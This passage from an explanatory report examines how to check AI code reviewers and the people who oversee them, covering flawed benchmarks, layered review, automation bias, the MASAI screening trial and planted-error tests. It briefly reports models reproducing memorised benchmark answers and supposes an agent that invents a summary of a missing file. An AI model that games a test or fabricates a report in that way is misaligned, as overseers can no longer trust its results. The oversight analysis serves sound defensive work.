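For the subscription company, this means a second AI's verdicts are poor reference answers for the first, even if the two AIs come from different companies. (Shared errors also limit how much an extra layer of AI review can catch.) The company needs at least some reference answers from another source. How many it needs depends on the models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that verdicts from a reviewer no more capable than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of trusted answers needed.

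### Software tests and later events

When an AI reviews code, a company can check its verdict by running the program to see whether it does what it should, without relying on anyone's opinion of the code. But somebody has to write the tests, and the tests can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that compares models on 500 real software issues. A model reads a description of the issue and changes the code, and hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these, chosen because the company's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description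 for 59.4 percent of the 138.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

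The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors picked because a strong model found them hard. They found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Picking hard problems also made the audit much better at finding tests that reject sound work, which show up among the problems that models fail, than tests that accept faulty work, which are mostly among the problems that models pass.

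Such flaws distort an AI reviewer's score as well as a programmer's. Suppose the subscription company tests its reviewer on 50 sound changes and 50 faulty ones, and its tests wrongly reject 10 of the sound ones. The tests then label 60 changes as faulty. A reviewer that judged every change correctly would flag only 50 of those 60 and score 83 percent. A reviewer that had learned the tests' arbitrary requirements, perhaps through training on them, would score 100 percent.

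The test answers might also have been in the reviewer's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, because the code was public and was probably in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. An AI reviewer tested on famous public bugs may likewise be recalling them from training.

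OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers found tests that could let an incomplete solution pass in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1 percent.

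Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 must have passed some broken ones. To guard against automation bias in the audit, each engineer formed a view before seeing the AI's analysis. But the oversight regress remained, because the engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged and could not find any broken tasks it missed. Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws, and in 2026 Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems.

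Later events can complement tests. When a customer complains of being charged twice and the company traces the error to a change from March, it knows for certain that the change was faulty, even if it passed the tests and engineers approved it. But, like the past incidents Anthropic used to test its own reviewer, this evidence covers only faults that caused visible trouble. The company also needs examples of sound changes to measure the reviewer's false alarms. A change that has caused no complaints for a year is probably sound, but it may have a fault that only an unusual customer would trigger.

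### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics and some parts of software, a proof can replace both opinions and tests. Someone writes the claim and the argument for it in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

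This ends one part of the oversight regress, because the company no longer has to ask whether the proof's author was competent or its reviewer attentive. It still relies on the checker, but the checker is a single program that changes little and does the same narrow job for every proof. Experts can study it closely, and others can write a second checker to compare with it. *Ascertaining Learning* proposes that students hand over to AI only as much as they can independently verify. A proof checker raises this limit a great deal, because running it takes almost none of the skill needed to find or follow the proof.

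Somebody still has to confirm that the formal claim matches what people meant. Suppose the subscription company asks an AI to prove that its software never charges a customer twice for the same invoice. The proof may be flawless, but customers will still pay twice if the software sometimes issues two invoices with different numbers for the same month. A claim can also be true only because nothing can satisfy its conditions. For example, if it applies only to invoices that are both paid and unpaid, the checker will accept any conclusion about them. To catch such problems, a person has to read the claim and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If an AI wrote both the claim and the proof, that person is the only protection against a claim that is easier to prove than the intended one.

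In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include claims about famous open questions, and that neither mathematicians have confirmed these claims nor has the independent panel OpenAI consulted about the release endorsed them. Checking a major result by hand can take months or years, and no group of referees could quickly read hundreds of manuscripts with that much care.

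According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. On 7 October, a day after the release, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 more. A proof checker such as Lean would normally catch a sign error, which a human reader can easily miss. The 17 removed or revised manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but this figure can't be used as an error rate because specialists can have read only a small part of the collection in a day. Techno-Science also notes that a Lean proof can't show that a result is new or important.

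Proofs like these could help test AI reviewers. Researchers could give a reviewer the ordinary written version of an argument, ask whether it is correct, and compare the verdict with the checker's. But this method would mostly supply sound arguments. An argument that nobody has managed to translate into Lean may be wrong, or it may just be hard to translate. A test made up of checked proofs would therefore measure false alarms well but reveal little about how many faults the reviewer misses, and a reviewer that approved everything would score perfectly. The three withdrawn manuscripts are more useful for measuring missed faults than dozens of the proofs that passed, because people know where the mistake is in each.

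## Does another layer of review catch more errors?

Another layer of review catches many more errors if it misses different errors from earlier layers, but hardly any more if it misses the same ones. People also tend to check less carefully when someone or something else is checking too. The best measurements come from breast-cancer screening, where AI support helped radiologists find more cancers with far fewer readings. A human reviewer may not improve accuracy when the AI is better at the task, and in some experiments people made the result worse.

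### What three layers should achieve

Suppose three layers review every billing change at the subscription company, and each misses 10 percent of the faulty changes. If they fail independently, the second misses 10 percent of what the first let through, and the third misses 10 percent of what remains. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of the faulty changes. Of 10,000 faulty changes, 10 reach customers.

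Now suppose that 5 percent of the faults are invisible to all three layers, perhaps because they break the refund rule that nobody wrote down. Each layer still misses 10 percent overall if it misses all of these and about 5.3 percent of the others. Together the layers miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01 percent, so 501 faulty changes reach customers instead of 10. The company can't discover this by measuring each layer's miss rate separately, because each rate is 10 percent either way.

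A fourth layer of the same kind would catch about one of those 501 changes. A colleague from the finance department who misses 30 percent of every kind of fault would catch about 350 because she knows the refund rule, even though she is a worse reviewer overall than any of the three.

Extra layers also raise more false alarms. The table assumes that each layer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound changes, independently of the others.

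| Rule for stopping a change | Faults missed if layers are independent | Faults missed if 5% are invisible to all | Sound changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer objects (no others) | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three layers objects | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

If the review layers are independent, stopping a change after a single objection prevents many more faults than waiting for two. If the layers tend to miss the same faults, stopping after one objection prevents few extra faults and still blocks one sound change in seven.

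### What makes layers independent

Giving each layer different information usually matters most, because reviewers who read the same record all miss what it leaves out. For example, one layer could read the code, another could run it on last month's invoices and compare the totals, and a third could ask the finance department what the totals should be. Each can then catch faults that don't show up in the information the others have.

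Using different methods helps reviewers catch more errors, even when they have the same information. An engineer who reads a calculation may overlook a rounding error that shows up as soon as she runs it. Training also matters, because people who learned from the same teacher tend to have the same gaps. This applies to AI reviewers too, since models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

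Incentives can also make reviewers fail together. If the company judges all three by how many changes they release, they will probably all approve doubtful ones before a deadline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees the work should not benefit from its approval.

Reviewers also become less independent when they see each other's verdicts, but a reviewer who knows what worried a colleague can examine that point more closely. The company can get some of the benefits of both independence and shared information by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the others' and then discuss the disagreements.

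The best extra layer may be one that looks only for faults the others miss. If the finance colleague checked only the refund rules and caught 90 percent of the invisible faults, only about 51 of the 10,000 faulty changes would reach customers.

### How people behave when they are not the only check

The calculation treats each miss rate as fixed, but people's miss rates can rise when they get help. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button to respond to events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. Those students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

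The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. If the aid and the students had failed independently, both would have missed about 0.18 events. The actual figure was more than 13 times that. The aid was still useful overall because it helped with the events it did announce. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

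Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch the instruments and also solved multiplication problems. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of those events and followed 3.25 of those instructions, with no significant difference between crews and individuals.

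If a person working alone misses about 31 percent of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should miss about 10 percent. The crews missed far more than that. The second student's arithmetic may partly explain this, and students in a single session may behave differently from professionals. A related simulator study found that automation bias persisted in crews of real pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

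Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching them about automation bias helped somewhat. Students with this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

The report also describes 70 students who read about a pilot whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine to shut down. The students learned how reliable each source was, and most followed the more reliable one. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator followed bad instructions because they did not look at the other evidence, rather than because they dismissed it. This conclusion is tentative because the students' decisions were imagined, but it suggests that the company should show its second reviewer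 contrary evidence directly, such as recalculated customer bills beside the AI reviewer's approval.

People may also put in less effort when others share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task in groups of three as they did alone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials wanted to add more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that each guard may leave the hard work to the others, which Sagan calls social shirking. An extra guard can also defeat the whole system, for instance by helping a thief, and managers may take greater risks because they feel better protected.

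All three problems can arise in code review without any dishonesty. An engineer may skim because two colleagues will also read the change. An extra AI reviewer with permission to edit the code may introduce a new fault. The company may release riskier changes because it trusts the three layers of review.

Reduced effort alone would have to be severe to make extra reviewers harmful. If one careful reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, three careless ones who fail independently do better as long as each misses less than 46 percent. For two reviewers, the limit is about 32 percent. The greater danger is that all the reviewers become careless for the same reason, such as trusting the same AI approval. Together they may then catch little more than one of them would alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and reached a similar result. In the simulation,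 adding guards could make security worse when failures affected the whole system, while shirking wasted effort and made those failures more damaging. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, and Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully before adding guards, not proof that more guards never help.

### Two radiologists, or an AI and usually one

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). That is a modest gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of radiologists.

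The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested an arrangement that required fewer readings by radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists always saw the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see the system's marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without the marks.

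The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

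| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The 12 percent reduction in interval cancers could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The result narrowly met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent.

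The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

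The sensitivity figures have a related weakness, because they count only cancers that doctors eventually found. Doctors found about 420 screening and interval cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so the second group probably had more that were still undetected. Those cancers don't count as misses, so the two radiologists' 73.8 percent may be too high.

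The layers of review in MASAI were not designed to be independent. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, Lång and colleagues wanted the risk score to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. They argue that the AI caused no harmful automation bias because the false-alarm rate did not rise. But a radiologist could also be too quick to clear an examination with a low score, and that would show up as missed cancers. The interval cancers are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that any such effect did not outweigh the AI's benefits.

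The AI also directed second readings to where they were most useful. In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7 percent of examinations with the highest risk score contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Single readings of the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7 found six cancers. Reading those examinations again would have taken a lot of time and probably found few more. Software companies could similarly reserve a second human review for risky changes, if their risk scores are accurate. The scores may not be accurate for changes that break an unwritten rule.

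ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, kept its layers more separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Replacing the second human layer with AI therefore worked in both designs, but the designs have not been compared directly, so it is unclear whether hiding the AI's verdict is better.

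Neither result shows how such layers perform after years of use. The MASAI radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided reading throughout the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe.

### When the person makes the result worse

These studies compared one human arrangement with another, so they can't show how the AI would have done alone, but the interim MASAI results give some indication. The AI marked 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists called back 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. If the AI had called back all 490, most of the other 301 would probably have been false alarms, though the radiologists may also have dismissed some cancers. In the lower-risk group, the radiologists called back 114 women because of symptoms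 the women had reported, such as a lump. The AI didn't have this information because it read only the images.

Across many other tasks, adding people to AI has often failed to improve accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the reason for the pattern still applies.

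Suppose an AI reviewer is right in a share *a* of cases. The engineer corrects a share *d* of its wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturns a share *c* of its right ones. She raises accuracy only if the errors she fixes outnumber the ones she adds:

(1 − a) × d > a × c, or d / c > a / (1 − a)

If an AI reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, an engineer who checks its verdicts reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. At 95 percent, she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times. An engineer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the AI reviewer becomes more accurate.

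Later evidence from medicine fits this, though there isn't much of it. Sánchez's review finds that AI help improved detection in randomised trials of tasks such as reading mammograms. The review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, 16 points higher than the doctors who could have copied its answers. But someone had already gathered and selected the information in the written cases, which is a large part of a doctor's job. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and doctors may since have learned to use AI better.

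The case for removing the human layer is that if the AI is more accurate and people can't tell when it is wrong, their corrections do more harm than good and their approval gives false reassurance. Some systems already work without a person checking each result. Sánchez describes one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images at the time. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, which met the targets set with the American regulator. People still judged the system by testing it against known answers before doctors relied on it.

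Accuracy is not always the right measure, however, because it counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. In the earlier example, the AI reviewer passes 955 changes, five of them faulty. Suppose the engineer catches three of the five and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the 950 sound ones, which is 19. Her review then lowers the share of correct verdicts from 99.5 to 97.8 percent. Ignoring the time it takes, her review is still worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm, as a fault that charges thousands of customers twice surely would.

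Mitchell and colleagues defend human oversight, but mostly against a different objection, that people will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned (reliably do what people intend). They reply that this depends on future advances that nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also argue that perfect agents are unrealistic, because systems that adapt to many users will face conflicting needs and will sometimes fail.

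None of this shows that a given person improves a given verdict. A legal requirement may force the company to keep its engineer, but it doesn't make her catch more faults. The argument about conflicting needs is more useful because if sales wants generous refunds and finance wants strict ones, somebody who knows about the dispute can catch a problem that the AI reviewer cannot see in the code. That is a good reason to keep a person who has this knowledge, but a much weaker reason to keep one who only rereads what the AI has read. Mitchell and colleagues' main claim, that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, strengthens the case for removing the human reviewer unless their proposed remedies work.

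The subscription company could test, for each kind of change, whether engineers improve on the AI reviewer's verdicts. It could take past changes whose faults it already knows and compare the AI reviewer's verdicts with those the engineers reach after seeing the AI's. If the engineers are less accurate than the AI reviewer on formatting changes but more accurate on refund changes, the company can let the AI review formatting changes by itself and use the saved hours for refunds. The comparison would not measure the practice that engineers lose when they stop reading routine changes.

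## Can planted errors show whether a reviewer still works?

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer still finds the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. They can also make the reviewer better at finding those kinds, but they may not help it find other faults and sometimes lead to more false alarms. The best evidence comes from people who search images for weapons, tumours or letters, so applying it to code requires some caution.

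### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb in the luggage they X-ray, so an airport can't judge them by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe. The system records her answer and, if she spots the threat, immediately shows a message that it was fictitious. The threat exists only in the image, so nothing dangerous gets through if she misses it.

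Many countries require this system. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener who catches too small a share of the planted threats must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work. Screeners typically catch 80 to 90 percent. They caught 88 percent at the airport that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

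These figures leave out false alarms. A measure of skill called d′ accounts for them. A screener who catches 88 percent of the planted threats and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless bags has a d′ of about 2.8. If she catches the same share of threats but flags 20 percent of harmless bags, her d′ is about 2.0.

The planted threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and the ratings imply that about 34 percent of planted images look wrong. Some had technical flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag. The screeners had just spent an hour learning about such flaws, so they may notice fewer at work. But an earlier study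 found that screeners on the job do recognise some planted images because the images look artificial. A screener who learned to look for these signs could score well and still miss a real gun.

It is hard to know how much the system improves detection, partly because the performance data are classified. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, but the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners also found the work more engaging.

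### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

One explanation is that people give up sooner after many empty images. They may also want stronger evidence before they report something they don't expect to see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that people often do notice the target but have already pressed the wrong button out of habit. They gave 20 people a similar search and let half of them correct their previous answer.

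| Images with a target | Targets missed, no corrections | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the effect in this experiment, but they don't always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which people kept missing rare targets in harder searches even when they could change their answers. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. A company should probably let engineers withdraw an approval within a few minutes of giving it, since this takes almost no effort, but it shouldn't expect that to solve the problem.

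The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. An engineer who sees a fault once in three years has the same disadvantage.

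A good AI reviewer makes faults rarer for the person who checks after it. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the subscription company's changes were faulty before the AI review, but about 0.5 percent (five in 955) of those that reached the engineer were faulty. If the AI reviewer caught 99 percent of the faults, she would see about one faulty change in 1,900. As faults become rarer, she could start missing a larger share of those that reach her without having lost any skill.

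### What planting changes

The company could restore the original fault rate by adding 45 changes with known faults to the 955. The engineer would then have 45 more changes to review, and 50 of the 1,000 would be faulty.

Experiments suggest that this can work. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether their answers were right. In that experiment, people searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 images each, with targets in half of the images. People missed fewer of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, so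 their d′ stayed about the same. According to Chen and Howe, later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer found that such bursts also raised d′.

Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the task instead, as airports do. In one of their experiments, 160 students looked for two rare targets, the letters T and O, among similar shapes. When all the planted targets were Ts, people became better at finding real Ts but not real Os, and vice versa. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the better people became at finding real instances of it.

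Another experiment that tracked 32 people's eye movements suggests why. Planting raised the share of real targets they found from 68 to 76 percent, but they didn't look at more items on the screen before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often. Planted errors may therefore direct a reviewer's attention more than they increase her effort.

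The company would therefore do better to plant faults like those the AI reviewer has missed, such as past billing errors that customers reported, than to reuse the 45 faults it caught. Those 45 are realistic and already available, but they could train the engineer to look for exactly what the AI already finds. The company will have far fewer examples of missed faults, so it may need people from finance to help invent others.

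Planting errors also takes time that the company could spend on a second reviewer. Chen and Howe compared these two uses in simulated breast screening. In one arrangement, two people checked every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. Real targets appeared in 4 percent of the ordinary images, and the extra images raised the overall rate to 44 percent.

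The people who saw the extra images seemed to find more of the real targets. But in the version with more realistic tumours, their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and their d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth a clinical trial. They tested only 14 people in each version, mostly students, and planted far more targets than a company would. Still, if the subscription company's false-alarm rate tripled from 2 to 6 percent, its engineers would wrongly reject 57 of the 950 sound changes instead of 19. The company therefore needs to measure false alarms before and after it starts planting faults.

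It is unclear how much of this applies to code. Researchers have found the rare-target effect in many tasks, including spotting road hazards and reading medical images, but these are all visual searches. An engineer who expects no faults may well read less carefully too. However, she finds a wrong refund by working out what the code does rather than by noticing a shape.

### Rewarding the person who checks

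Planted errors can also give a reviewer a reason to look. The economist David Rahman proved a theorem about this in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). The theorem concerns an employer who hires a monitor to check that a worker follows a rule.

If the worker always obeys, the monitor can report that all is well without looking, and she will always be right. If the employer pays her for each violation she reports, she may invent some. Rahman's solution works roughly as follows:

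1. On a few randomly chosen days, the employer secretly tells the worker to break the rule. On all other days, the employer tells him to follow it.
2. The monitor doesn't know which days are which, so she has to look to find out what he did.
3. The employer rewards her for reporting the violations it ordered, and penalises her for reporting a violation on a day when it told the worker to obey.
4. On those ordinary days, the employer pays the worker only if the monitor reports that he obeyed. He expects her to look, so he obeys.

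If the monitor does see a violation, she assumes that the employer ordered it and reports it to earn the reward.

Suppose a day's checking costs the monitor $10 worth of effort, and the employer orders a violation on 2 percent of days. Checking is worthwhile if the reward for each reported violation is more than $500, because 2 percent of $500 is $10. If the employer orders violations on only 0.2 percent of days, the reward has to exceed $5,000, although the average cost per day is the same. The employer can make ordered violations as rare as it likes if it can pay large enough rewards. The arrangement fails if the worker tells the monitor which days are tests.

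This is a good answer to Hurwicz's worry that guardians might cheat. The employer doesn't need a second monitor to watch the first, because it arranged the violation itself on some days and so knows the right answer on those days. But the theorem applies only if a monitor who shirks will, at least on some days, report differently from one who looks. If the engineer can't recognise a double charge even when she studies the code, her reports will be the same whether she looks or not, and a larger reward won't improve them.

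To find out what is wrong, the company can offer the engineer a reward for catching planted faults. If she then catches many more of them, she probably had the skill but was not using it. If her results don't change, she more likely needs training, better information or more time.

### Canaries in AI-written work

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output to test whether the person overseeing the agent notices them. If she misses them, the company could give her a break, move her to other work for a while or retrain her. The company can test the agent in a similar way by asking it to summarise a file that no longer exists. A faulty agent may invent a summary instead of reporting that the file is missing.

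Mitchell and colleagues prefer to combine planted errors with other signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Those signs are ambiguous, because a reviewer may also speed up as she gains experience or as the work becomes simpler. A planted error is better evidence because its correct answer is known.

A single missed canary is weak evidence, although they call missed canaries "direct evidence of degraded judgement". An engineer who normally catches 60 percent of faults misses two in five even when her judgement hasn't degraded. The company needs to plant enough faults to distinguish a bad reviewer from a good one having a bad week. If it planted 20, it could set a pass mark of at least eight caught. An engineer who catches 60 percent of faults would fail about 2 percent of the time, and one who catches 20 percent would pass about 3 percent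 of the time. The five natural faults in the earlier example were often too few to tell these two engineers apart.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the engineer's catch rate fell from 60 to 50 percent, the company would probably not detect the decline even if it planted 100 faults beforehand and 100 afterward.

The company also has to decide where to plant the faults. Faults planted before the AI's review test the AI, and the engineer sees only the ones it misses. To test whether the engineer still looks when the AI has found nothing wrong, the company has to plant a fault after the AI's review and attach a false approval. It then needs an automatic block to keep any planted fault she misses from reaching customers, because a planted fault in code is real, unlike a projected gun.

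Software developers have planted faults for decades, but mainly to check whether their automatic tests catch them. Neither Bara nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial of planted faults with code reviewers on the job. In such a trial, researchers could give planted faults to a randomly chosen group of reviewers, then compare how many natural faults that group and the other reviewers miss. The trial would have to be large or long, because natural faults are rare and some take months to appear.

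### Testing people with and without the AI reviewer

An engineer may miss a canary because she lacks the skill, trusted the AI's approval, or ran short of time, and the miss alone doesn't show which. Gan and Gan describe a more formal test that separates a lack of skill from poor use of the AI reviewer.

The company first chooses the kinds of error it needs people to catch. It then collects cases that the reviewers have not seen and has independent experts establish the right answers. If there are too few natural errors, it plants errors in work that the experts have verified. It also includes cases without errors to measure false alarms. People then review comparable sets of cases with and without the AI reviewer, and the company scores the AI reviewer alone on the same cases.

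| Test | What the company can learn |
|---|---|
| People without the AI reviewer | How well they would detect errors if it failed |
| The AI reviewer alone | How much it could add, and whether it has got worse |
| People with the AI reviewer | How well the two work together |

In Gan and Gan's earlier example, the engineers and the AI reviewer should together reach a d′ squared of 8.96 and catch 91 percent of errors. If they reach only 7.5 in the test, they catch about 86 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The shortfall could arise because the engineers defer too much to the AI, because both rely on the same evidence, or because the AI reports only a pass or a fail and not its confidence.

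Repeating the AI reviewer's test with cases from current work can also reveal an unnoticed failure. If the company has changed its pricing, for example, the AI may no longer recognise a wrong charge. Its approvals would look the same as before, but its d′ would fall.

The main practical difficulty is that the test needs many cases. An engineer who catches half of the faults at a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.645. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for her d′, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.15 to 2.14. At the same false-alarm rate, that corresponds to catching anywhere from 31 to 69 percent of faults. If each case takes 15 minutes, even this imprecise estimate would take her 50 hours.

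Adding clean cases makes the estimate more precise, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often they occur. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16 and the range narrows to between 37 and 63 percent, but the test would still take 125 hours.

With a test of the smaller size, the company can tell whether its engineers are far below a demanding standard, such as catching 90 percent of errors, but not whether they have lost a little skill since last quarter. To detect a small decline, Gan and Gan recommend more cases, longer intervals between tests, or combining the results of several people. The shortfall in the example above could also easily be due to chance in a test with 200 cases.

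### What people do when they know about the test

Even a precise test covers only the kinds of error planted in it. Gan and Gan suggest planting, for example, a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test in AI-produced research, but a reviewer who catches both may still miss a mistake nobody thought of. The company has this problem with its unwritten refund rule. If the people who design the test don't know the rule, they can't plant a violation of it, and every engineer may pass.

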